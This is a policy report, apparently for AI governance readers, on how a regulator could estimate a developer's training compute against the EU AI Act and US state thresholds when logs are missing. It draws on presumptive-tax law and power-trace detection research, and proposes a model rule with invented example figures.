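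The Joint Research Centre study compares the two formulas on 23 models whose developers had published enough information for both. The results differed by an average factor of 1.4 (±0.68). The study cites earlier work which found that the methods usually agree, and differ by at most a factor of two, even when researchers have to guess some of the inputs.

In the invented case, the estimate from tokens is 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. If the estimate from chips were higher by the average disagreement, a factor of 1.4, it would be 8.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is still below 10<sup>25</sup>. If it were higher by the largest disagreement, a factor of 2, it would be 1.26 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is above 10<sup>25</sup>.

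The real uncertainty is probably greater for a developer without logs. The 23 models came from developers that had published their figures, and developers with records good enough to publish from are not very representative of those with unusable records. The BFH made a similar objection to the choice of businesses behind the table of sector ratios.

Erben and colleagues want developers to report both estimates, and would treat a more than tenfold difference as evidence that something is wrong. That test would expose a crude lie, but it is far too loose to determine whether a run of about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP exceeded the threshold. They also suggest combining the estimates with a harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the lower one. The harmonic mean of 8.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> is 7.1 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

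Averaging doesn't help if the developer supplied both sets of inputs and made them match. According to the study, comparing a company's own figures with one another can't reliably detect fraud. The comparison is more convincing if the chip-hours come from a cloud provider's bill and the parameter count from the model itself.

### Dividing the chip-hours

Dividing the chip-hours among jobs is the hardest part of the estimate. The hypothetical developer may have used some of its 5.76 million chip-hours to train the model in question, some on failed experiments, and some to answer customers' queries (*serving*, or inference). A tax officer has a similar problem with a bank account that contains takings, loans and gifts. But he can ask the bank who made each deposit, whereas perhaps nobody outside the company knows which job a chip was running at a given time.

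Developers don't always run training and serving on separate machines. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) models a data centre where the two share chips. Customers' queries take priority and training gets whatever capacity is left, so the split changes throughout the day. Two jobs can also run on one chip at the same time, and Erben and colleagues note that current tools can't then measure each job's utilisation separately. The number of jobs can also be very large. According to *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), records from one laboratory in Shanghai contain 880,000 training and serving jobs over six months in 2023, or nearly 4,800 a day.

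#### Power and network recordings

Researchers have had some success in telling training from serving by a chip's power use. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of a single accelerator and recorded 930 five-second traces. Their classifier distinguished training from serving and from other kinds of computing with 97 per cent accuracy, including on models it had not been trained on.

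A regulator is more likely to have a meter for a whole building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for that situation. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls with them. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs when the operator was not trying to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. It needs at least two readings a second, so an ordinary half-hourly meter, which would average about 1,800 of these cycles into one reading, is not enough.

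Kimpson and colleagues used simulated power data, not recordings from a real data centre, and their method detects a regular rhythm that other equipment could also produce. The method can indicate that the chips were training a model on a given night, but it doesn't identify the model or measure the FLOP used.

Other methods require the developer's cooperation at the start. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), researchers first recorded the current a chip drew during permitted work, then flagged anything that looked different. They caught at least 99.9 per cent of prohibited training periods. But if an operator secretly trains a model during that first recording, the monitor can treat training as normal and miss it later without any warning. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would timestamp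 a coded record of all data entering and leaving a data centre, so the operator could later show that its declared jobs matched the traffic.

All of these methods need measurements recorded at the time, so they would help a regulator only if its sensors were already in place when the developer's logs became unusable. Similarly, a till's running total helps a tax inspector only if the till recorded one.

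#### Working out what is left for training

Without such recordings, the regulator can estimate the other uses and subtract them. Serving is easier to estimate because customers have bills for it. Suppose invoices show that the invented model processed 2 trillion tokens for customers during the 60 days. Serving takes about two operations per parameter per token, so it used 2.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, just over 1 per cent of what the chips could have done at peak speed.

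Serving may still have used a large share of the 4.61 million active chip-hours if the chips spent most of their serving time waiting. It would have taken 0.79 million chip-hours at 10 per cent utilisation and 1.57 million at 5 per cent.

| | No serving | Serving at 10% | Serving at 5% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Active chip-hours left for training | 4.61 million | 3.82 million | 3.04 million |
| Training compute at 60% utilisation (FLOP) | 9.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 8.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 6.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
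| Utilisation needed to reach 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 38% | 46% | 58% |

The last row lets the regulator check the developer's explanations against one another. Suppose the developer says serving ran at 5 per cent utilisation and failed experiments used another million chip-hours. That leaves about 2 million chip-hours for training the model. To process 15 trillion tokens in that time, the chips would have had to run at 87 per cent utilisation, far above the normal range. The developer must have overstated the other uses, trained on fewer tokens than it said, or used chips that don't appear on the bill.

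*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls a broader version of this exercise compute accounting. The operator declares everything its chips did, inspectors verify some of the jobs by rerunning parts of them, and the operator tries to show that too little capacity remains for a forbidden run. An Australian taxpayer does much the same when she accounts for all her income and spending to prove that she had no hidden takings. Like her, the operator may need a lot of good records.

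#### Failed experiments and earlier work

Failed experiments leave less evidence than serving, because there are no customers to ask. They are also hard to define. A developer may stop a run after two weeks and change a setting. Those two weeks are part of the final model's training if the developer continues from the latest checkpoint, but not if it restarts from scratch and keeps only what it learned.

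Experts disagree about whether such work should count. Erben and colleagues would ignore discarded branches and include only the final run, since the experiments did not directly change the finished model. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count everything the developer spent on the project, because the developer could otherwise exclude much of its work by labeling it as something else. Their example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose V3 model became known for a budget of about $6 million. They say DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the outputs of a more powerful model, R1, and that the $6 million leaves out the compute used for R1.

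Under the broader definition, a regulator without logs doesn't have to separate the failed experiments from the final run if both belong in the total. The regulator would still have to divide general research among all the models that benefited from it, and Casper and colleagues accept that some ambiguity is unavoidable. They propose that developers keep an itemised account of each activity, with the calculation and the reasons for any estimate. A developer that had done this before its logs became unusable would be in a much stronger position, especially if it had sent copies to someone else.

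The regulator can also make the opposite mistake and leave out training done before the period the bills cover. If the invented developer began with a model on which it had already spent 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and the rule counts that work, its total rises from 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> to 1.03 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Overlooking the old model would make the compute estimate too low, whereas a tax examiner who overlooks a café owner's old savings taxes her on too much income. The 60 days of cloud bills would not show the earlier work, so the regulator has to ask what the developer started with.

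## What present AI law lets a regulator presume about compute

The European Union's AI Act and the European Commission's guidelines on it settle fairly clearly whether the law counts the compute a developer spent on an earlier model that it then built on. The Act also has a presumption that bears on who must prove the total if the developer's logs are gone. This presumption resembles the tax rule but is different from it.

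### From compute to capability

The Act's strictest rules for models apply to general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks competently. Under *Article 51* (European Commission edition, as amended to 27 July 2026), a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has these capabilities if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

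The law lets a regulator presume what a model can do from a compute figure, but it doesn't let the regulator presume the figure itself. Suppose a law presumed that any café with more than 50 seats was a large business. An inspector who had counted 60 seats could presume the café was large without further proof. But if the owner had destroyed the floor plan and removed the seats, the law wouldn't let the inspector presume that there had been 60.

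A best-judgment assessment would need a second presumption, one that lets the regulator set a compute figure when records are missing, and neither Article 51 nor Article 52 contains one. The Act instead relies on the developer to do the calculation, much as VAT law relies on the trader's return. Once a developer has passed the threshold, or knows that it will, it has two weeks to notify the European Commission. The Commission expects developers to estimate the total before the main training run starts, because they have to reserve the chips in advance anyway. If the estimate is below the threshold, they should keep monitoring their compute use. The notification should give the figure to two significant digits and explain any approximations.

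The developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission's guidelines put the "burden of adducing evidence" against the presumption on the developer, which on its own sounds like a burden of production. But under *Article 52*, in the European Commission's edition, the Commission must reject the developer's arguments if they are not sufficiently substantiated and the developer "was not able to demonstrate" that its model presents no systemic risks. The developer therefore seems to bear the burden of persuasion as well. The standard in the guidelines, arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption, looks more demanding than the balance of probabilities that an American taxpayer has to meet.

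Suppose a developer reports 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, but its model scores far below the leading ones. The developer has a reasonable case against the presumption, since the comparison is with the most advanced models at the time, and Llama 3.1 405B had already used about four times the threshold in 2024. It can submit benchmark results and details of the model's design and data. It can't argue that its safety measures have removed the risk, because the Commission treats such measures as part of complying with the rules. Before rejecting the developer's arguments, the Commission must show it a draft decision and give it access to the file. The developer has to comply in the meantime, just as a British trader must normally pay the assessed VAT before appealing.

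All of these rules depend on already having a compute figure. If a developer says it used only 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, it has nothing to rebut, and the Commission cannot use the presumption until someone establishes a figure above the threshold.

### When the developer does not notify

If the Commission becomes aware of a model "presenting systemic risks" without having been notified of it, Article 52(1) lets the Commission designate it as a model with systemic risk. According to the guidelines, this covers a developer that should have notified the Commission but didn't. The developer's duties then date back to when its model met the condition, and the Commission may fine the developer for failing to notify.

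The Commission can also designate a model under Article 52(4), using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines confirms that this power extends to models below the compute threshold. The criteria, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, include benchmark results, the number of registered users, and the model's reach in the EU market. The Act presumes that reach to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. Under Article 52(4), the duties start when the Commission informs the developer of its decision. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons.

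Designation resembles a best-judgment assessment in that the Commission can act without the developer's cooperation. Article 52 doesn't confine the Commission to the developer's own records, so it could presumably use cloud bills, electricity readings or old checkpoints. But the article doesn't make lost logs evidence of any particular figure, or require the developer to disprove the Commission's estimate. If the surviving evidence supported 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP equally well, the Commission would probably have failed to show that the model had passed the threshold.

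The Commission might not need to estimate a model's training compute. A tax authority has to estimate income because that is what it taxes, but the AI Act uses compute only as a proxy for capability. The Commission could instead test the model and designate it under Article 52(4) if it matched the most advanced models. This would work well for a very capable model with suspiciously little declared compute, but much less well for an ordinary model near 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which may be well behind the leaders. For an ordinary model, the compute figure determines who bears the burden of proof. A developer above the threshold must show that its model is not among the most advanced, while the Commission must show that a model below it has capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

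### Information, evaluations and fines

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models on the EU market to keep technical documentation that covers, among other things, the computational resources and energy used for the model. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these developers, can ask for it. The Act exempts developers of open-source models from this duty if they meet certain conditions and their models don't pose systemic risk.

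The exemption causes a problem when logs are missing. A developer that releases an open-source model and believes it used 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would conclude it needn't keep the documentation showing whether that figure was right. If the true figure was 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, it should have kept that documentation.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and other information from developers. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. Article 93 lets it request measures, from reducing a risk to recalling the model. Under Article 101, it can impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

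Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, describes how the Commission should conduct evaluations and fining proceedings. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a page with the regulation's official text, it entered into force on 10 August 2026 and covers technical access to models, independent experts, access to the file and limitation periods. The law firm CMS reported that the draft would have let the Commission require access to source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure.

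Access of that kind could provide good evidence for an estimate. An expert can count the parameters from the weights, and the infrastructure might contain checkpoints that the developer had forgotten. But none of these powers expressly lets the Commission set a compute figure when it finds too little evidence, whereas section 73(1) lets HMRC do this for VAT. The Commission could fine a developer for not keeping the required documentation, but the fine wouldn't put the model above the threshold.

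### What counts as training compute

The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) on 18 July 2025, according to its download page. They don't bind developers, and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. It does not appear to have revised them. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates guidelines on the subject to 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another, but these dates are probably mistakes, because what it describes matches the 2025 text.

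For the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold, developers should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Of the two proposals described earlier, this is broader than counting only the final run and narrower than counting the whole project. The count includes fine-tuning and the compute used to write artificial training text (*synthetic data*), unless that text is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute used to generate all 100. The count excludes safety tests and experiments that only taught the developer's staff something.

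The following invented example shows how much the definition can matter.

| What the chips did | FLOP | Counts? |
|---|---:|---|
| Main training run | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Yes |
| Wrote private training text, most of it discarded | 1.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Yes, all of it |
| Recomputed results to save memory | 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No |
| Ran failed experiments | 1.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No |
| Tested the model for safety | 0.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No |

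The chips performed 1.07 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, but only 7.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> count toward the threshold. A regulator with a record of every operation but not of its purpose would wrongly place this developer above the threshold.

If a developer builds on existing model weights, the compute used to train those weights counts too. The invented developer that had already used 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP on an earlier model is therefore over the threshold. It would have been under if it had only trained a new model on the earlier model's answers, because the guidelines then leave out the compute used to train the earlier model. They still count the compute used to generate the answers, unless the answers are publicly accessible. So a regulator without logs has to find out how the developer used the earlier model as well as how much compute went into it.

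The guidelines use a narrower definition for models without systemic risk, which covers only compute that directly contributed to updating the parameters. This definition applies to a separate, lower figure of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, above which the Commission will usually treat a model that generates text, speech, images or video as general-purpose. Under both definitions, every operation counts equally regardless of numerical precision, so training with 8-bit numbers does not reduce a developer's count.

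### Whose best judgement?

The guidelines let developers estimate their compute by any method, as long as the result is, "in the providers' best judgement", accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. "Provider" is the Act's term for the company that puts the model on the market under its own name. A British tax lawyer would recognise "best judgement" from section 73(1), where HMRC makes the judgment. The guidelines leave the judgment to the developer and give the Commission no matching right to substitute its own, so the estimate is closer to a trader's return than to an officer's assessment.

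The margin exists because developers may not know the exact total, for instance before training ends. If a developer reports 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and is right to within 30 per cent, the actual total is between 5.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 1.04 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A developer that reports anything between about 7.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> could therefore have crossed the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold while staying within the margin, and one that reports 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> might not have crossed it. The guidelines tell developers to notify if the estimate itself meets the threshold, but don't explain what to do when only the upper end of the margin does.

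Developers must also document their assumptions, method and uncertainties. This documentation is useful to a regulator even if the logs later disappear, because a note such as "we assumed 38 per cent utilisation, based on the first week" is evidence written before any dispute.

A developer that has lost its logs may be unable to meet the 30 per cent standard. For the developer that rented 4,000 chips, the cloud bill alone left a range from 4.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> to 1.23 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and even the midpoint could be off by 50 per cent. With a reliable count of parameters and training tokens, the developer could probably make a much more accurate estimate. The guidelines don't set out what happens if a developer can't meet the standard.

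### When the original model's compute is unknown

The guidelines come closest to a default compute figure in their rule for companies that modify somebody else's model. The Commission normally treats such a company as the provider of a new model if the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. A company that adds 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to a model trained with 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is over that limit.

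Often the company won't know the original figure, because the first developer never published it. If the company can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, section 3.2 of the guidelines replaces the limit with a fixed number. This number is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP (about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>) if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP (about 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup>) for other general-purpose models.

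In effect, the rule treats the original model as if its developer had only just reached the relevant threshold. This is usually bad for the company modifying the model. Suppose the original took 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a third of which is 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and the company adds 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The company is well under the limit if it knows the original figure, but otherwise it is over and takes on the duties that go with a systemic-risk model. It therefore has a good reason to ask the first developer for the figure or try to estimate it. The fixed limit is more generous than the true one, however, when the Commission designated the original model even though it used less than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

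The rule shows that the Commission is willing to use a fixed number when a compute figure is missing. But it resembles a presumptive tax more than a best-judgment assessment, because all original models in the same class whose compute is unknown get the same number, regardless of the evidence about each one. The number also replaces another company's figure. The company that modified the model must still estimate its own compute, and the guidelines provide no substitute for that estimate if its logs are missing.

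### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission describes technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where discussions are not enough.

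The Commission used one of the formal powers within weeks. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests for information. The first covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or joined the informal discussions. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. His firm represents developers before the AI Office, so he may have seen the requests.

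On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). None of these reported steps was based on a developer's missing compute records, so the Commission's approach to such a case remains untested.

The threshold may change. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to keep up with the technology. Based on an internal note, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. A higher threshold would change which developers are borderline, but those near the new threshold would face the same problem of proof.

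### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It counts both integer and floating-point operations, including those used in the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The definition is much shorter than the Commission's guidelines and has no comparable list of exclusions, so whether recomputation or synthetic data counts is more open to dispute.

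The California duties are mainly about disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and if they redact a published document they must keep the full version for five years. This duty doesn't cover accelerator logs. The state's attorney general can sue for civil penalties, but the law doesn't give an agency the power to audit a developer's compute or set a figure for it. In court, the attorney general would presumably have to prove that the model had passed the threshold. If the developer had destroyed its logs to avoid the case, an adverse inference might help the attorney general, but it wouldn't establish the size of the run.

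New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When the legislature passed it in June 2025, its main definition required both more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and a compute cost above $100 million. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's. A cost test is easier to apply when logs are missing, because a cloud bill shows the price, whereas the number of operations depends on utilisation. But under New York's original test, the state would still have had to establish the number of operations.

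Audit provisions, including any in Illinois's SB 315, need the same careful reading. An auditor who can inspect a developer's safety practices may find useful evidence of how much compute it used. But the auditor can no more set the missing figure than an accountant can set a café owner's tax bill, unless a statute also lets someone set it and makes the developer disprove it.

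## Setting a default compute figure for missing logs

A legislature must pass a statute to let a regulator set a figure for a developer's training compute when the logs are unusable. The model rule below was adapted from tax law for this report, and its numbers are invented. A few of its ideas come from published proposals, which are named where they appear. The rule produces a *default compute figure*, the amount of training compute that the regulator attributes to the developer unless the developer disproves it.

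### A model rule

1. A developer must keep accelerator logs for any model whose training could have reached the compute threshold if the chips had run at their theoretical peak throughout. Every month, it must send the running total to an independent custodian.
2. If the regulator can't rely on the logs, it must say in writing which ones, for which dates, and why. It may estimate only what those logs should have shown.
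3. The regulator must prefer records of the run itself, then meters and cloud data for the same machines, then a test of the same program on those machines, and only then figures from other developers' runs.
4. The regulator must send the developer a provisional figure, the calculation behind it, the plausible range, and its reasons for choosing that point in the range.
5. The developer has 60 days to show that its model was probably below the threshold.
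6. An independent tribunal may replace the figure with its own, using any evidence available by then.
7. The regulator may fine a developer for failing to keep logs, but it may not raise the figure as a punishment.

A chip's theoretical peak is useful for deciding which developers have to keep logs, although it is a poor guide to how much compute they used. An H100 running at its 16-bit peak takes about 2.8 million chip-hours to perform 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so a developer with 4,000 of them could reach the AI Act's threshold after 29 days at the earliest. A developer that used fewer than 2.8 million chip-hours can't have crossed the threshold at any utilisation. The calculation has to use the peak for the fastest number format the developer might have used. It also has to include the compute already used to train any model the developer builds on. If that model took 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP,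 the developer would need only 1.7 million more chip-hours to reach the threshold.

The duty has to begin below the threshold because developers just under it will most need to prove that they stayed under. The custodian's monthly totals work like a till's running grand total. If the logs later fail, nobody has to estimate compute for the months already reported, although the regulator may still want to check those totals against the cloud bill. Casper and colleagues proposed the itemised account of compute, and this report adds the monthly copy.

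The written finding in step 2 makes this a restricted power. Thuronyi explains that a general power to estimate tax gives officials the most flexibility, while a restricted one gives taxpayers procedural defences and can lead to arguments about whether the conditions were met. He advises drafters who choose a restricted power to word it so that such arguments are rare. The rule could, for example, let the developer challenge the finding only together with the figure, so that a dispute about the state of the logs doesn't delay a decision on how much compute the developer used.

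The order of evidence follows the German courts, which prefer a business's own data to comparisons with other businesses. For the developer with 4,000 chips, a reliable record of the model's size and training tokens would come before the cloud bill. Benchmark scores are not on the list because they are more useful for choosing which developers to investigate than for measuring a run's compute.

The regulator also needs a starting assumption about chip-hours that nobody can assign to a job. Erben and colleagues recommend defining training compute to include all computation that directly contributed to updating a deployed model's parameters, unless it meets clear criteria for exclusion. The model rule could take a similar approach to missing evidence by treating unexplained hours as training unless the developer shows that the chips were used to answer customers' queries or run experiments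 that don't count. This is harsher than their proposal, and it is fair only if the developer had a duty to record which hours were training and which were not.

American courts let a taxpayer overturn an estimated figure without proving the correct one, while Australian courts usually don't. A threshold allows a simpler test than either, because the developer only has to prove which side of the threshold its compute fell on. If it can show that its model used between 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a range entirely below the threshold, it wins even if the exact number remains unknown.

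This rule gives the regulator considerable discretion, especially over utilisation. Thuronyi observes that tax methods with this much discretion are generally rebuttable, because officials would otherwise have too much power to act arbitrarily. Steps 5 and 6 are therefore essential to the rule.

### Three defaults for the same chips

Suppose only the cloud bill survives. The regulator knows the chip-hours but not the utilisation, which it thinks was between 20 and 60 per cent. It could use its best estimate of 40 per cent, the top of the range at 60 per cent, or the theoretical peak of 100 per cent.

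The table compares these defaults for 100 hypothetical developers with identical bills and no usable logs, whose true utilisation is spread evenly over the range. It shows the figure each default would give them for three rental lengths. Figures above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP are in bold.

| Rental of 4,000 H100s | Developers truly above the threshold | Best estimate (40%) | Top of range (60%) | Theoretical peak (100%) |
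|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 days | 0 of 100 | 5.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 8.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | **1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>** |
| 60 days | 28 of 100 | 8.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | **1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>** | **2.05 × 10<sup>25</sup>** |
| 80 days | 59 of 100 | **1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>** | **1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>** | **2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup>** |

A high default figure puts all 100 developers above the threshold until they rebut it. The theoretical peak does this even for the 40-day rental, in which a developer would have needed 73 per cent utilisation to cross the threshold. All 100 would have to prove that they hadn't crossed it, when they almost certainly hadn't. HMRC may not charge a trader more than it believes he could owe, and a default set at the theoretical peak would fail the same test.

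The 60-day rental is the hard case because a default set at the best estimate would exempt all 28 developers above the threshold, while one set at the top of the range would impose the duties on those 28 and also on the 72 below it. Before any rebuttals, the higher default does less harm only if missing one developer is more than about 2.6 times as bad as wrongly burdening one (72 ÷ 28).

If 54 of the 72 can rebut the default by proving that they were below the threshold, the regulator wrongly burdens only 18. The higher default would then do less harm even if wrongly burdening a developer were one and a half times as bad as missing one. This calculation leaves out the cost of the disputes and assumes that none of the 28 above the threshold wins a rebuttal by mistake. It also assumes an even spread of utilisation, which nobody has measured among developers without logs. If most of them ran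 at 20 to 30 per cent, as some published runs did, far fewer than 28 would be above the threshold, and the case for the higher default would be much weaker.

The regulator can use different defaults for different developers. British law lets a tax officer choose the highest plausible income when a dishonest trader is hiding the facts, and the model rule could reserve the top of the range for similar cases. A developer that had handed over its cloud bills, checkpoints and meter readings would get the best estimate, 8.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. One that refused to show the regulator checkpoints it still had would get 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The higher figure is still an estimate, because a developer has little reason to hide checkpoints that would support a lower one.

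Better evidence can remove the need to choose between defaults. Half-hourly meter readings for these chips bring even the top of the range just below the threshold. A regulator that applied the harsher default without first asking for the readings would repeat the IRS's mistake with the painter Portillo.

Fixing the figure at the theoretical peak and allowing no rebuttal would cost little to administer, but it would change what the law regulates. Thuronyi says that a presumption nobody can adjust up or down is really a tax on whatever the authority uses to calculate it. By the same logic, this default would regulate the rental of 2.8 million chip-hours, whatever the developer did with them. There may be good reasons to regulate chip rentals, but a country that wants to do so should do it openly. Thuronyi makes a similar point about minimum taxes on turnover, saying that a country that wants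 a sales tax should adopt one openly.

### What a developer gains by having no logs

Suppose the duties above the threshold cost €6 million over a model's life, and the penalty for missing logs is €5 million. If the default figure is below the threshold, a developer that crossed the threshold and has no logs avoids the duties and pays only the penalty. It is then €1 million better off than a competitor that kept its logs and complied.

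The regulator may not always be able to impose the penalty. Some developers will blame a storage failure, and the regulator will believe some of them wrongly. If only half of the developers who deliberately got rid of their logs end up paying, the penalty has to exceed €12 million. In general, a default below the threshold rewards missing logs unless:

penalty × chance of paying it > cost of the duties avoided

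The AI Act's maximum fine is at least €15 million, which would be large enough in this example. But the duties might cost a large developer far more than €6 million, particularly if they delay a release.

If the default figure is above the threshold, an honest developer can lose money instead. Suppose it used 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and lost its logs through no fault of its own. Disputing the figure costs €0.5 million and succeeds 80 per cent of the time, so the average cost is €0.5 million plus a fifth of €6 million, or €1.7 million. Accepting the duties would cost €6 million, so the developer is better off disputing the figure. If its evidence were so poor that it had less than an 8 per cent chance of winning, it would do better to accept the duties, even though it doesn't owe them.

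A developer that really was above the threshold can also dispute the figure. If a false rebuttal succeeds 20 per cent of the time, it saves €1.2 million on average and costs €0.5 million, so the developer gains €0.7 million before any penalty.

| | Default below the threshold | Default above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Truly above, got rid of its logs | Gains €6 million, less any penalty | Gains €0.7 million, less any penalty |
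| Truly below, lost its logs by accident | Loses nothing | Loses €1.7 million |

With the higher default, a penalty that the developer is certain to pay needs to be only a little over €0.7 million, instead of €6 million. The lower default protects honest developers but requires a much larger penalty for dishonest ones. Large penalties are risky because the regulator will sometimes mistake an accidental loss of logs for a deliberate one, and a wrong penalty of €12 million does far more damage than one of €1 million.

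The combined rule assigns the best estimate to developers who cooperate and the top of the range to those who withhold evidence. But a developer that deletes everything and convincingly claims an accident still gets the lower figure. The best safeguard is to have developers send their running totals to the custodian every month. A developer that has done this gains little by deleting its own logs, and if it hasn't, the regulator can penalize that failure without having to prove what happened to the logs. The penalty for missing monthly totals should therefore be large enough to cover the duties avoided, while the penalty for losing the logs can depend on fault.

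None of this affects a developer far above the threshold. If it used 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, it has the same duties whether the default is 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> or 8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so only the penalty gives it a reason to keep logs. In tax, by contrast, a higher estimate usually means a higher bill, however large the business.

### What a harsh default does to record-keeping

Thuronyi's point that the risk of a higher bill encourages people to keep accounts should apply to logs as well. Using the invented figures, if a developer below the threshold has a 10 per cent chance of losing its logs and facing the higher default, its expected loss is €170,000. It would be worth spending up to that amount on backups that removed the risk. If the default were below the threshold, the developer's only reason to spend money on backups would be to avoid the penalty.

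A harsh default can improve record-keeping only up to a point. A developer that already keeps a second copy of its logs in another building can't do much more, so raising the figure from the top of the range to the theoretical peak mostly adds to the burden on developers that lose logs by honest accident. It could even discourage some record-keeping, because a small developer that thinks it could never rebut the figure may decide that it will have to comply whatever its logs show.

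Developers can also choose not to keep logs, so a weak default resembles an optional tax. Logue and Vettori (2011), in *Narrowing the Tax Gap Through Presumptive Taxation*, analyse a scheme in which small businesses could pay either ordinary income tax or a tax on a presumed profit. In their example, the presumed profit is 30 per cent of receipts and the tax rate is 35 per cent, so a business pays $10.50 on every $100 it receives. A business that made 50 per cent would owe $17.50 under the income tax, so it chooses the presumed figure and saves $7. A business that made 10 per cent would owe $3.50 under the income tax, so it chooses that instead. The government collects less than if every business had to use the same system, and it loses more when profits vary more within the trade.

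A default set at 40 per cent utilisation would sort developers in the same way. A developer that achieved 55 per cent would prefer the default to its own logs, while one that achieved 20 per cent would produce its logs. Utilisation varies widely between runs, so by the same reasoning the losses could be large. The duty to keep logs and the penalty for breaking it are meant to stop developers from choosing the default.

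The same sorting could distort the default over time. Logue and Vettori warn that a government should not update its presumed profit margins using only the businesses that choose the presumptive tax. Those businesses have high profits, so the presumed margin would rise, more businesses would leave, and the margin would rise again. A compute regulator faces the opposite danger, because it would learn the true utilisation mainly of developers who rebutted its figure, most of whom would have low utilisation. If it updated the default from their results, the figure would drift down and more developers would find it attractive to have no logs. The regulator should instead update the range using all developers that have to keep logs, including those that never had a dispute.

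#### How much to announce in advance

Yitzhaki (2007) argues in *Cost Benefit Analysis of Presumptive Taxation* that a tax authority that respects basic human rights has to announce the basis of a tax before imposing it, because taxation would otherwise be random and arbitrary. But advance warning lets people change their behaviour to reduce the tax, and these changes are a cost to the economy.

Logue and Vettori give an example based on Israel's *tachshiv*, a guide that presumed a business's income from features such as a restaurant's opening hours, location and number of waiters. If the number of tables affected the tax, a restaurant might remove tables that would have earned it money. The guide began in 1954, and tax officials kept using it informally for several years after it formally ended in 1975. In an earlier version of his paper, Yitzhaki draws on what he calls a rare publication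 of the authorities' methods for judging whether declared income was reasonable.

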